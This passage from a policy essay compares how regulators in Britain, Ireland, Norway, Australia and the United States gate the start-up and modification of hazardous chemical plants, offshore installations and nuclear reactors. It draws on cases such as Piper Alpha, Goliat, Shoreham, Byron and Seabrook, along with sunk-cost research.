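Ireland implements the same European directive with a stricter permission requirement. Under the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), an operator may not build, operate or raise its stocks to the upper tier without a "positive conclusion and permission". The authority assesses the safety report within four months. If it finds gaps, the operator has one chance to fill them, normally within a month, and the authority decides within two months of receiving the extra information. If the report still falls seriously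 short, the authority rejects it and the operator must start again with a new one.

An Irish operator usually gets an answer within about seven months, and the authority can refuse a report without proving that the plant is dangerous. The Irish procedure seems better for a new site, where there is no plant to inspect and the report is most of the evidence. The British procedure leaves more room to correct a report through discussion, but the company is less certain when the discussion will end.

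### Permission to hold the substances

A company also needs hazardous substances consent, a separate permission under planning law to keep dangerous substances on a particular site. The local planning authority usually decides, after consulting HSE and the environment agency. HSE advises whether the authority should grant consent and maps the area where an accident would pose a significant risk to people off the site. The authority must then consult HSE about future developments in that area.

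A company may need this consent to hold 2 tonnes or more of hydrogen, according to *Hydrogen planning isn't the end of the road*, an article by the law firm Burness Paull. A site can therefore hold too little hydrogen for COMAH to apply and still need consent.

The developer of the HyBont project in Bridgend, Wales, planned to make hydrogen with solar power. The council and the Welsh Government strongly supported the project, but many residents objected to hydrogen storage near homes and businesses. HSE did not object to the planning application but later advised against hazardous substances consent. The developer said HSE's concern was the lorry trailers that would carry hydrogen to customers. It paused the planning application and all work on the site while it discussed the problem with HSE.

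HSE also advised against consent for a hydrogen refuelling station for Metrobus, a bus company in Crawley, because of the people nearby, including at a school. It advised this in April, and the application was still undecided on 21 November. In both cases, the problem was where and how the company would store the hydrogen. A developer could have raised this with HSE before settling the layout.

If HyBont had passed this stage, it would still have had to submit the COMAH reports if it held enough hydrogen. The table shows how the steps fit together for an imaginary plant holding 60 tonnes, using the longer of the Scottish Government's suggested lead times. The imaginary company wants to start building in October 2027 and operating two years later.

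| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Send the pre-construction report and apply for hazardous substances consent |
| 1 June 2027 | Notify the regulator of the planned construction |
| 1 October 2027 | Start building, if the regulator's conclusions have arrived |
| 1 April 2029 | Send the pre-operation report |
| 1 June 2029 | Notify the regulator of the planned start of operation |
| 1 October 2029 | Start operating, if the second conclusions have arrived and the company has consent to hold the hydrogen |
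| 1 April 2034 | Latest date to finish reviewing the safety report, if nothing requires an earlier review |

The company would also need planning permission before it built anything. Hazardous substances consent covers the presence of the hydrogen rather than construction, so the company could build the plant first and apply for consent later. That would be risky, and the Scottish Government advises companies to prepare the application alongside the pre-construction work.

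### Changing a site that already runs

Regulation 9(7) also makes some operators wait for the regulator's conclusions before making a modification that changes the site's inventory of dangerous substances. As worded, the rule applies only to a "new establishment". *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* define this as a site built or brought into operation since 1 June 2015, or one that has entered COMAH or changed tier since then because its inventory changed.

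Controls are weaker for a site that was already in the upper tier in 2015 and has stayed there. Before a change that could significantly affect major accident hazards, its operator must review the safety report and send any revisions to the regulator, but doesn't have to wait for the conclusions. HSE's *Understanding COMAH* says operators will get an answer on a revised report within four months, or six if the changes are more significant, so the operator could finish the work before the answer arrives. Two neighbouring plants could make the same change under different rules because one opened in 2010 and the other in 2020. There is no obvious safety reason for giving the older plant more freedom.

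Even the weaker gate works only if operators review their safety reports when they should. The law requires a review every five years, as well as before a significant change, after a major accident, and when new knowledge justifies one. According to SLR Consulting's *COMAH safety reports*, most companies wait until the five-year deadline approaches. By then, a plant may have had a dozen small changes that nobody has considered together.

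### Growing into the upper tier

A site can also reach the upper tier without submitting a pre-construction report, typically because a lower-tier operator gradually stores more dangerous substances. COMAH treats crossing the threshold as the start of operation, so the operator must send a safety report and receive the conclusions before then. This makes up for much of the missing pre-construction review, but the inspectors read about the layout years after the site was built, when changing it is expensive.

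The crossing is easy to miss because the operator has to add different substances together. It divides the quantity of each by that substance's upper-tier threshold and adds the results for substances with the same kind of hazard. A total of 1 or more puts the site in the upper tier. The threshold is 50 tonnes for hydrogen and 200 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas, so a site with 25 tonnes of hydrogen and 90 tonnes of the petroleum gas has a total of:

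25/50 + 90/200 = 0.95

If the operator adds 5 tonnes of hydrogen, the total rises to 1.05. This puts the site in the upper tier, although it holds well under the threshold for either gas. The change isn't visible, so if the operator hasn't done the sum, the regulator may not find out until its next inspection.

COMAH is more lenient when a site changes tier for a reason other than a change in its inventory, such as when a substance is reclassified as more dangerous. The operator then has one year to notify the regulator and two years to send a safety report, and may keep operating in the meantime. An immediate shutdown would be harsh on an operator that had changed nothing, but people nearby face the same hazard during those two years as afterwards.

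### The American pre-startup review

American chemical companies carry out their own check before starting a hazardous process. The federal process safety management standard, enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires a pre-startup safety review at new facilities. It also requires one at modified facilities if the change is big enough to alter the recorded safety information about the process. Before bringing in highly hazardous chemicals, the company must confirm that:

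- The construction and equipment match the design specifications.
- Adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place.
- A new facility has had a hazard analysis and the company has dealt with its recommendations, or a modified one has met the rules on managing changes.
- Everyone who will operate the process has completed their training.

The company doesn't have to send the review to OSHA or wait for a reply. The review has one advantage over a British safety report because it happens when there is a plant to look at. Someone walking along a pipe may notice a valve fitted backwards that someone reading a report would probably miss. A careful British operator will make similar checks at handover, so the two approaches can be combined.

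This arrangement is weak because the company that wants to start the plant also decides whether it is ready. On 23 March 2005, an explosion during the restart of a unit at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP's own procedures called for a pre-startup review, but investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had carried one out. No regulator was waiting for the review, so nobody outside the company could notice that it was missing. COMAH's two reports would not have exposed the omission, because a British operator doesn't need the regulator's conclusions to restart an unchanged unit after maintenance.

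## Putting an offshore installation into operation and changing it

Workers on an offshore platform can't walk away from a fire, and they sleep close to the equipment that might cause one. This is one reason British law sets a stricter condition for operating offshore than for operating a chemical site. The regulator must accept the offshore installation's safety case before it can operate.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

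On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental, started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 people.

The government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the inquiry's report to Parliament in November 1990. According to Hansard (1990), Wakeham said that government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, some of which had led to prosecutions. But Cullen thought the system put too little emphasis on checking how Occidental managed safety. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said there were only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

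Cullen proposed that each operator assess its whole installation, including its management, major hazards and means of escape, and submit the result as a safety case. No new installation should start operating until the regulator had accepted its case, and operators of existing platforms should submit theirs as soon as practicable. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The government agreed to all of these proposals.

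Some companies objected that onshore rules did not require acceptance. Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's new offshore division, replied in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that onshore reports then only had to supply information, while an offshore case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. He thought it inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not decide whether it had succeeded. Chemical safety reports now have to include demonstrations too, so that argument no longer distinguishes the two regimes. His other reason, that offshore workers are isolated and exceptionally vulnerable if an accident escalates, still distinguishes them.

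The first safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, and safety cases for existing installations had to be accepted by 30 November 1995. The effect of this requirement is hard to separate from that of the Piper Alpha disaster. In a survey of 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nine said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report.

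### The British gates in order

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) distinguish production installations, such as oil platforms, from non-production installations, such as drilling rigs and floating accommodation. The main gates are:

| Step | Minimum notice | What the company must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new production installation | Enough time to use comments the regulator makes within three months | No acceptance needed |
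| Starting a production installation | Six months | Acceptance |
| Bringing a rig to work in British waters | Three months | Acceptance |
| Drilling a well | 21 days | The end of the notice period, with no objection |
| Some other well work from a production installation | 10 days | The end of the notice period, with no objection |
| Starting a combined operation | 21 days | The end of the notice period, with no objection |
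| Making a material change to a safety case | Three months, or six weeks if it concerns a combined operation | Acceptance |
| Converting a rig to production | Three months | Acceptance |
| Dismantling a fixed installation | Three months | Acceptance |

The regulator can shorten any of these periods. For oil and gas, HSE shares the regulator's role with the energy secretary, whose officials handle environmental matters. The version of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* in force since April 2026 also covers carbon storage and hydrogen production at sea, which HSE regulates alone.

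The operator of a new platform sends the regulator a design notification before it submits its field development plan. The regulator must reply with comments for the operator to take into account, or state that it has none. It can also demand documents relevant to the future safety case, but it can't veto the design at this stage.

The operator must also appoint an independent verifier before it completes the design. The verifier reviews the plans for the parts of the platform that could cause a major accident or are there to prevent one, and examines those parts during construction. The operator pays for this work and must record any reservations the verifier has about the scheme.

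The binding decision comes much later, on the safety case, which the operator must submit at least six months before operation. Operation begins when drilling from the platform could first release oil or gas, or when oil or gas first comes aboard. Barrell expected the submission deadlines to leave time for discussion "before irrevocable decisions are taken". The design notification comes early enough for that, but a platform is usually almost finished six months before its first oil. The company has a strong reason to act on early comments only if it believes the regulator would later refuse a platform that had cost billions.

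HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance on the previous rules, warned inspectors that accepting a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". After acceptance, the operator must follow the procedures in the case. The regulator can direct the operator to revise the case, allowing at least 28 days, and can suspend it if the revision is unacceptable. The installation may not operate during a suspension. The regulator can also prohibit operation more quickly if it decides that the proposed safety measures are insufficient.

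### Wells and combined operations

Drilling a well can be among the most dangerous things a company does offshore, but the regulatory check beforehand is weaker than for dismantling a platform. Until 30 June 1996, the company needed written consent for each well. It now sends a notification and may start when the notice period ends, unless the regulator objects. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator, the partnership through which HSE and the environmental officials work, complains in its guidance that companies still ask when they will receive approval. The regulator does not issue approvals, because it takes no part in the decision to drill.

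Inspectors have had the power to object since 2015. Before then, they had to use a general power to prohibit work that risked serious personal injury. An operator can appeal against an objection, so inspectors need substantial grounds based on evident risk. If a company gives only the minimum notice for drilling, inspectors have three weeks to find those grounds before work can start, which is a short time to understand an unusual well.

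The arrangement is practical for companies, which do a lot of well work, much of it routine. A single notification can cover years of standard jobs that workers do by lowering tools on a wire. Companies can also respond quickly when drillers meet unexpected rock. If the drillers have to steer around it towards the same target, the company notifies the regulator of the change as soon as practicable and doesn't have to wait another 21 days. But if the company switches to a different method of controlling pressure in the well, it must send a new notification.

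An independent well examiner reviews the design, but the well operator appoints the examiner. Most offshore regulators elsewhere require consent for wells, according to the same British guidance. The British rule makes it clear that the company is responsible, but it lets a dangerous well proceed if a busy inspector misses the problem.

In a combined operation, work on one installation could affect the risks on another, as when a drilling rig works beside a production platform. Each may have an accepted safety case written as if the other weren't there. The companies must therefore agree on how they will work together, and must notify the regulator, which can object.

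### What makes a change material

A material change to a safety case has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Under HSE's test, a change is material if it is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. A management reorganisation might meet that test even if the equipment does not change.

Under the regulations, moving a production platform to a new location is always a material change, and a well operation never is, however dangerous, because it has its own notification. The operator has to judge any change the regulations don't settle. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, published by OEUK, the trade association for the British offshore industry, places examples on a five-step scale from "yes" to "no" and lists the factors that might change where each one falls. Under HSE's test, replacing a worn pump with an identical one would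 not be material, but installing a large gas compressor beside the living quarters probably would be if the accepted case had assumed that no serious explosion could happen there.

A platform can also change a great deal without any one change being material. Suppose the operator seeks acceptance only for changes that raise the risk of a major accident by at least 10 percent, and makes eight changes a year that each raise it by 2 percent. The operator submits none of them for acceptance. After five years and 40 changes, the risk is 1.02⁴⁰, or about 2.2, times what the regulator accepted.

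The main safeguard is a thorough review of the safety case at least every five years. The operator must send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing, but the review doesn't need the regulator's acceptance. The review will reveal gradual change only if the reviewers compare the platform with the one described in the safety case the regulator last accepted. Comparing it with the previous year's platform would show only another eight minor changes.

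Long safety cases make this harder. DNV's *The problem with safety cases* found that many exceed 1,000 pages, and that companies often miss the effects of minor changes on them. DNV has an interest in the problem because it sells a service for shortening safety cases, but the regulator heard much the same complaint. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) reported that safety cases were still growing and becoming less usable, but most of the companies, safety representatives and inspectors HSE consulted thought the regime was still fit for purpose.

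### Installations that arrive already built

A drilling rig may have worked in other countries for years before its owner brings it to Britain. The owner doesn't have to send a design notification, and the British verification scheme need only be in place before the rig enters British waters to work. The regulator can refuse to accept the safety case or press for alterations, but it can't influence a design that shipbuilders finished a decade earlier. The safety case must cover the hazards of everything the rig can do, so the owner doesn't normally need to have it accepted again for each new well.

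A purpose-built floating production vessel gets earlier scrutiny, because its operator must send a design notification even if a foreign yard builds it. The difficulty comes when the vessel leaves the yard, because finishing work at sea is slow and expensive. Every worker needs a bed and a helicopter seat, and bad weather can stop both the flights and the lifting. British law has no hold point at departure, so a company under pressure to show progress may tow out an unfinished vessel and later ask for permission to use it, when sending it back would be extremely costly. Some installations, such as Norway's abandoned Yme platform, never become fit to use.

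### Norwegian consent and Goliat

Operators in Norway need the regulator's consent for specified activities, including exploration drilling, diving, putting an installation into use, making major alterations and running it beyond its planned life. Norway has no general requirement for a regulator to accept a safety case. The regulator was the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024, when it became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority.

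Goliat is a floating production vessel on an oil field in the Barents Sea. Its operator, the Italian company Eni, had it built in South Korea and originally expected production to start in late 2013, according to OE Digital's *Eni granted Goliat flotel extension*. The vessel did not reach Norway until April 2015. That month the authority allowed Eni to use the living quarters and cranes, well before it decided on the vessel as a whole. A separate permission let Eni keep a floating hotel alongside until the end of November. Dividing consent this way let people live and work on the vessel before it took on any oil.

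In a June 2015 audit of logistics, including cranes and lifting, the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that Eni had still not corrected many of the technical and operational faults from earlier audits. The electrical installations also had problems, and Eni asked Statoil, its Norwegian partner in the field, to help fix them. According to Offshore Energy's *Eni edges closer to Goliat production, after consent granted*, the authority announced in December that it would not grant consent until Eni could show that it was ready for start-up.

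The authority granted consent on 19 January 2016, although work remained both before and after start-up. Statoil had not yet set a date for its own readiness check of the vessel (Oilfield Technology's *Use of Goliat FPSO approved*). A spokesman for the authority said that Eni could start using Goliat but still had to finish verifying some equipment and report back (Marine Link's *ENI Gets Conditional Consent to Start Arctic Goliat Field*, 2016). Eni also had to confirm in writing that the vessel was ready.

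In December the authority had required proof of readiness before it would consent, but in January it accepted a plan for becoming ready and left the final check to the companies. Statoil knew a great deal about running offshore platforms, which made it a useful reviewer. But it was not independent, because it owned 35 percent of the field and was also losing income from the delay.

Production began in March 2016. In June a wire rope running onto a winch struck a deck worker on the head and seriously injured him. The authority investigated the accident for six months. In September 2017 an audit found faults in 38 percent of the vessel's explosion-protected electric motors, which must be built and maintained so that they can't ignite leaking gas. Eni itself classed 3.5 percent as serious, according to OE Digital's *Eni's Goliat to restart production*. On 6 October the authority ordered Eni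 to stop production until it had surveyed the motors and reduced the risk of ignition. Oil & Gas Journal's *PSA* (2017) reported in mid-December that Eni had met the conditions and could resume production.

Motors can deteriorate in 18 months at sea, so the audit does not prove that all these faults existed when the authority gave consent. But electrical safety was one of the known problems in 2015, and a systematic survey of the motors before start-up would have been a natural condition of consent. In 2019 Norway's Auditor General criticised the authority's supervision of Goliat, including its decision to grant consent while Eni still had known faults to correct. The authority's power to stop production worked in 2017, but by then workers had spent a year and a half on a vessel holding oil and gas.

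### Australian staged acceptance and Prelude

Australia requires an accepted safety case, as Britain does, but the operator can submit it for one or more stages of a facility's life, such as installation, operation, modification or decommissioning. The regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), can accept the case for only some of those stages and attach conditions. It has 90 days to decide on a new case, or to explain why it needs longer, and 30 days for a revised one. Regulations made in 2024 kept this system and added a design notification for new production facilities.

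Staging allows the vessel to be moored before the operator has written detailed operating procedures. The operator can also use what it learned in one stage to prepare the submission for the next. But the regulator has to look at how the stages overlap. Workers may still be installing equipment in one part of a vessel after gas has arrived in another, and a case written for either activity alone could miss the combined risk.

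Prelude is a 488-metre vessel, built in a South Korean yard, that Shell runs off the coast of Western Australia. It produces natural gas and cools it into a liquid for export. Gas first flowed from its wells in December 2018, but an electrical fault stopped production for most of 2020.

On 2 December 2021, a small fire in an electrical room led to a loss of power across Shell's Prelude vessel. Power was unreliable for about three days, which affected safety equipment, communications, and evacuation by helicopter and boat. Inspectors from the regulator, NOPSEMA, concluded that Shell did not sufficiently understand how the power system could fail, how its parts depended on each other, or how to recover it. NOPSEMA directed Shell to keep production shut down until it could show that Prelude could recover essential power after a failure and keep its safety systems working in the meantime. Shell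 resumed exports in April 2022.

NOPSEMA had already accepted Prelude's safety case for operation, so the case had either missed these dependencies or described a recovery that didn't work in practice. A total loss of power is difficult to test on a plant full of liquefied gas and much safer to test before the gas arrives, which is a good reason to make recovery from a blackout a condition of starting up. The 2021 direction was at least clear, because it covered a specific ability that Shell had failed to show during a real emergency and could demonstrate without proving that the whole vessel was safe.

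### Shell's Arctic well

An American permit issued in 2015 had an even simpler condition. Shell wanted to drill an exploration well in the Chukchi Sea, off Alaska, where a blowout could have been very hard to stop before winter ice covered it. One of the main defences was a capping stack, a heavy set of valves lowered onto a well to seal it. Shell's was on the icebreaker *Fennica*, which had damaged its hull in early July and gone to Oregon for repairs.

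On 22 July the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the federal offshore regulator, allowed Shell to drill only the upper part of the well. Shell could not enter rock that might contain oil until the capping stack was on hand and ready to deploy within 24 hours. Shell started drilling on 30 July, and the regulator let it go deeper on 17 August, after the ship had arrived.

This hold point was clear-cut because it came just before the hazard and depended on something anyone could check. Inspectors did not have to judge whether Shell's preparations were broadly adequate, which is the kind of judgment the Norwegian authority had to make at Goliat. Waiting was also not very disruptive, since Shell had useful work to do in the upper part of the well. However, the condition relied on geologists knowing roughly where the oil-bearing rock began. Having the equipment nearby also did not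 guarantee that it would work on a damaged well in rough seas.

Shell had faced a similar condition in 2012, when it needed a working spill-containment system before it could drill into oil-bearing rock. A test that September badly damaged the system's containment dome. Shell drilled only the upper parts of two wells that year and did not get another chance to look for oil until 2015, when it found too little to continue.

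## Refusing permission to a plant that is already built

Shell could work on the upper part of the well while it waited for its capping stack, but a company with a finished power station has nothing left to do except start it. It has spent nearly all the money, interest is building up, and the regulator has usually approved every earlier step. Since the 1950s, critics of staged licensing have doubted that a regulator can refuse permission at this stage.

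### The Fermi case

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, let the Power Reactor Development Company start building Fermi 1, a reactor on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Commission's expert advisers were at best noncommittal about its safety. The Commission found enough assurance of safety to allow construction but put off the definitive finding until the company applied to operate the reactor.

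Three trade unions challenged the permit. In 1960 they won in the appeals court, which thought it highly probable that the company would get an operating licence if it kept its construction permit, according to the ruling published by Justia. The following June, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine* (1961) reversed that decision by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve some problems during construction. The company was building at its own risk, and both it and the government conceded that the Commission could not consider the company's investment when deciding on the operating licence. The Court would not assume that the Commission would break that rule.

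Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He argued that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side, partly because people would want to save the investment and partly because "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised much the same fear when Congress debated the Atomic Energy Act in 1954.

The majority's answer settles what the law allows, but an official can still give weight to the money already spent without writing it down. The later history of Fermi 1 doesn't settle the argument either. The Commission licensed the reactor, and in 1966 a loose metal plate blocked some of the coolant and part of the core melted, but the Commission's failure to notice a defect isn't evidence that it ignored one to protect the investment.

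### Five plants that never opened

Douglas's prediction was too strong if it meant that nobody would ever refuse a finished plant. Five well-known nuclear projects reached or nearly reached completion and never entered service:

| Plant | Approximate cost | Stage reached | Who stopped it | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf, Austria | 14 billion schillings, including upkeep and liquidation | Finished, never started | Voters, 1978 | Opposition to nuclear power |
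| Shoreham, New York | $5.6 billion | Tested at up to 5 percent power | State and local governments, with a settlement in 1989 | Evacuation and cost |
| Kalkar, West Germany | 7 billion marks | Finished and filled with coolant, but not fuelled | State government, until the federal government gave up in 1991 | Safety of fast breeders |
| Bataan, Philippines | $2.3 billion | Finished, never fuelled | New national government, 1986 | Safety and alleged corruption |
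| Lungmen, Taiwan | NT$280 billion | Unit 1 finished and tested without fuel, Unit 2 unfinished | Government from 2014, then voters in 2021 | Public opposition after Fukushima |

Politicians or voters made the decisive choice in all five cases, although Kalkar is harder to classify. These cases show that a society can abandon an expensive plant, but they are much weaker evidence that a safety regulator can refuse one permission to operate.

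Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum after failing to win over opposition members of parliament, according to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a history by the Austrian museum hdgö. He hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. Voters rejected the plant by fewer than 30,000 votes, with 50.47 percent against. The hint may have mattered in such a close vote, but the anti-nuclear group PLAGE reports that a 1980 poll of 1,500 people found 52.5 percent still opposed to the plant. Parliament had already banned nuclear power in December 1978, a month after the referendum. The owners kept the plant ready to run until 1985 in case Austrians changed their minds, then began selling its fuel rods and other parts, according to *After the referendum*, a page on the plant's website.

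Kalkar was a fast breeder reactor in West Germany, near the Dutch border. German states issue nuclear permits on behalf of the federal government. North Rhine-Westphalia had granted Kalkar a series of partial permits, but its government then turned against the reactor and withheld permission to load fuel, citing safety. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1990 that federal ministers could give the state binding instructions, but the project had lost much of its support by then. The reactor never operated, and the site is now an amusement park.

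In the Philippines, President Corazon Aquino's government took office in February 1986 and abandoned Bataan after the Chernobyl accident that April. Opponents also pointed to a nearby volcano and to allegations of bribery over the contract. The country still had to repay the loans for the plant, which it finished doing in 2007. In Taiwan, the government agreed to mothball Lungmen after mass protests in 2014, and in 2021 about 53 percent of voters rejected a proposal to revive it.

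Neighbours can also keep a non-nuclear plant from opening. In 1973, a fire inside an empty liquefied natural gas tank on Staten Island, New York, killed 40 people. Another company was building two large gas tanks elsewhere on the island. Residents fought the project, and those tanks never held the gas.

### Shoreham's two days of power

Shoreham came closest to opening. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) first expected to spend $65 million to $75 million on it, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996). The plant ended up costing $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in financing costs. Suffolk County, which surrounds the plant, withdrew from LILCO's emergency planning in 1983, and the county and the state argued that people could not evacuate the area safely.

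LILCO began low-power testing in 1985 with that dispute unresolved. American rules require no finding on off-site emergency plans before a reactor runs at up to 5 percent power, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations shows that this exemption was still in force in August 2026. Opponents asked a federal court to block the low-power licence because LILCO might never get a full-power one. Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985) records that the court refused. The Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987) records that the court declined to rule on the opponents' environmental claims because LILCO had already done the testing.

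The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated that the reactor produced about two days' worth of full-power energy over two years. This was enough to contaminate it. Decommissioning cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the contaminated fuel cost another $115 million. Zwentendorf's owners avoided most such costs because they never started their reactor.

In February 1989 LILCO agreed never to run Shoreham. It would sell the plant to the state for $1 and raise its electricity prices each year for a decade. The NRC still granted a full-power licence that April, by four votes to none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. State law barred the new owner from operating the plant. Because the NRC had approved the licence, Shoreham isn't evidence that it was willing to refuse a finished plant.

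### Byron and refusal on safety grounds

The Byron plant in Illinois is a better test. On 13 January 1984 a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing board denied Commonwealth Edison an operating licence for two reactors there, on which the company was spending more than $3 billion. No such board had refused an operating licence before. The company won on seven of the eight disputed issues (NRC, 1984) but lost on quality assurance, the checks meant to show that contractors had done safety-related work correctly.

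In 1982 NRC inspectors found that Byron's contractors were not properly assessing the qualifications of their own inspectors, according to the appeal ruling that Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793*. The NRC team found no serious construction defects, but unqualified inspectors could have missed some.

To find out, Commonwealth Edison arranged for qualified people to repeat a sample of the original inspections, starting with each sampled inspector's first 90 days of work. An inspector passed if the second person agreed with at least 95 percent of the decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and at least 90 percent of those on the appearance of welds. The licensing board refused the licence before the final results arrived that February. An appeal board agreed that the doubts had justified withholding the licence. But it thought the licensing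 board should have waited for the results, and it told that board to hold another hearing.

All the sampled inspectors at the two contractors that had most worried the licensing board passed on objective matters, but one inspector at each contractor fell short on welds. Engineers found that none of the discrepancies affected safety. The board approved the licences on 16 October, nine months after refusing them, and the appeal board upheld the approval in December.

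Byron shows that an NRC board could withhold permission even after a company had spent billions of dollars on a plant. But the refusal was fairly easy to make, because the company could remove the doubt by collecting more evidence. The second inspectors could check only the work they could still reach, which is one reason to resolve doubts about inspectors during construction.

Owners sometimes give up before the regulator has to make a final decision, and a count of formal refusals would miss these cases. In November 1982 the NRC halted safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of quality problems. Its owners had spent about $1.7 billion on a nearly complete reactor, and they converted the plant to burn coal rather than pay to prove that it was sound. On the Yme oil field off Norway, the operator evacuated a new platform in 2012 after finding cracks in the cement supporting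 its structure. The platform never produced oil, and its builder paid the operator $470 million in a settlement that led to the platform's removal.

Japan's refusal of Tsuruga 2 in 2024 was harder to reverse than the refusal of Byron, because it was based on a geological fault, which the owner couldn't remove. Tsuruga 2 had run for more than 20 years, so the owner had recovered some of its investment.

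### Seabrook and the changed rule

Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire, gives Douglas's warning more support. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of a reactor. Six Massachusetts towns lay inside Seabrook's zone. In September 1986, with the first reactor finished, Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for them (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). He believed no plan could adequately protect people in a serious accident. About 50,000 Massachusetts residents lived in the zone, and beach visitors could raise the number there to between 150,000 and 200,000.

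The NRC proposed to accept plans written by the companies themselves. *Testimony Presented by Governor Michael S. Dukakis Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Dukakis, 1987) quotes a memo in which the agency's general counsel noted that companies had invested "billions of dollars". Dukakis opposed the plant and chose words that suited his case. But if he quoted the memo fairly, the general counsel was citing the investment as a reason to change a rule, even though the government had told the Supreme Court that investment could not be a reason to grant a licence.

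The commissioners unanimously approved the change that October, according to Education Week's *N.R.C. Acts on Nuclear Plant Evacuations* (1987). In a separate 4-1 vote, they let the company's own plan for the six towns be considered (the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Lifts Key License Delay for A-Plant*). Two years later an NRC appeal board found flaws in the plan for the New Hampshire side, but the agency indicated it might license the plant before the appeals ended (The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up*). The NRC issued a full-power licence in March 1990. Seabrook had cost $6.6 billion by the time it entered regular operation that year, according to the Bangor Daily News.

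The NRC had a reasonable argument apart from the money. Congress had given it the power to license reactors, but under the old arrangement a governor could block one by declining to plan for emergencies. The NRC also assumed that state and local officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they had said. A licensing board accepted that argument for Shoreham in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*. The assumption is probably right, but officials who have refused to plan and rehearse are likely to respond less well.

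The beaches and narrow roads around Seabrook were there before construction began. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained that its rules required applicants for construction permits to identify major obstacles to evacuation. According to Dukakis, Massachusetts raised the problem at that stage, and the NRC replied that the plant would not open until somebody had resolved it. The NRC thus had an early chance to decide the hardest question but left it until the plant was finished.

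### Experiments on sunk costs

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, reports experiments on whether such money affects people's choices. In one experiment, students imagined running an aircraft company that had spent $10 million on a plane designed to avoid radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10 percent of the budget. In another group, where the company had made no earlier investment, only 10 of 60 chose to spend $1 million on the same inferior plane.

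They also ran an experiment with real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly charged the full $15 or a discounted $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 of the five plays, compared with about 3.3 in each discounted group. The seats were equally good and everyone had been willing to pay full price, so the difference suggests that people went partly because they had paid more. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half of the season.

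Later results are mixed. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues tested a similar effect on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants said they were more likely to attend a football game in freezing weather if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, a modest effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. But Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) found no sign in a field experiment in Zambia that households used a water purifier more because they had paid more for it.

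Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) pointed out that the aircraft question doesn't separate money spent from progress, since a project that has absorbed more money is usually also closer to completion. When they varied the two separately, people responded strongly to how complete the project was and hardly at all to the money spent. A regulator looking at a finished reactor may therefore feel pressure to let it run even if nobody mentions what it cost.

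These experiments make Douglas's fear plausible, but they can't show how strongly it applies to regulators. Unlike a regulator, a student answering a hypothetical question doesn't have to publish reasons or face an opposing lawyer.

### Good and bad reasons to open a finished plant

Letting a plant run because it is already built can be sensible, as the earlier arithmetic on late gates showed. An official can check whether sunk costs are influencing the decision by imagining that the plant was a gift. If running it would still be worthwhile, the decision doesn't depend on what was spent. An official who would refuse the gift but approves the plant because it cost $5 billion is committing the sunk cost fallacy.

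Opponents can make the same mistake in reverse, by treating construction costs as a reason to close a plant when closing it won't remove them. The New York law that created Shoreham's eventual owner included the complaint that customers would face higher bills for construction if the plant opened. Customers still had to pay most of that cost after it closed. In 1994 the average household served by LILCO paid an extra $424 for a plant that generated no power for it. The risk or the future running costs could still have justified closing Shoreham.

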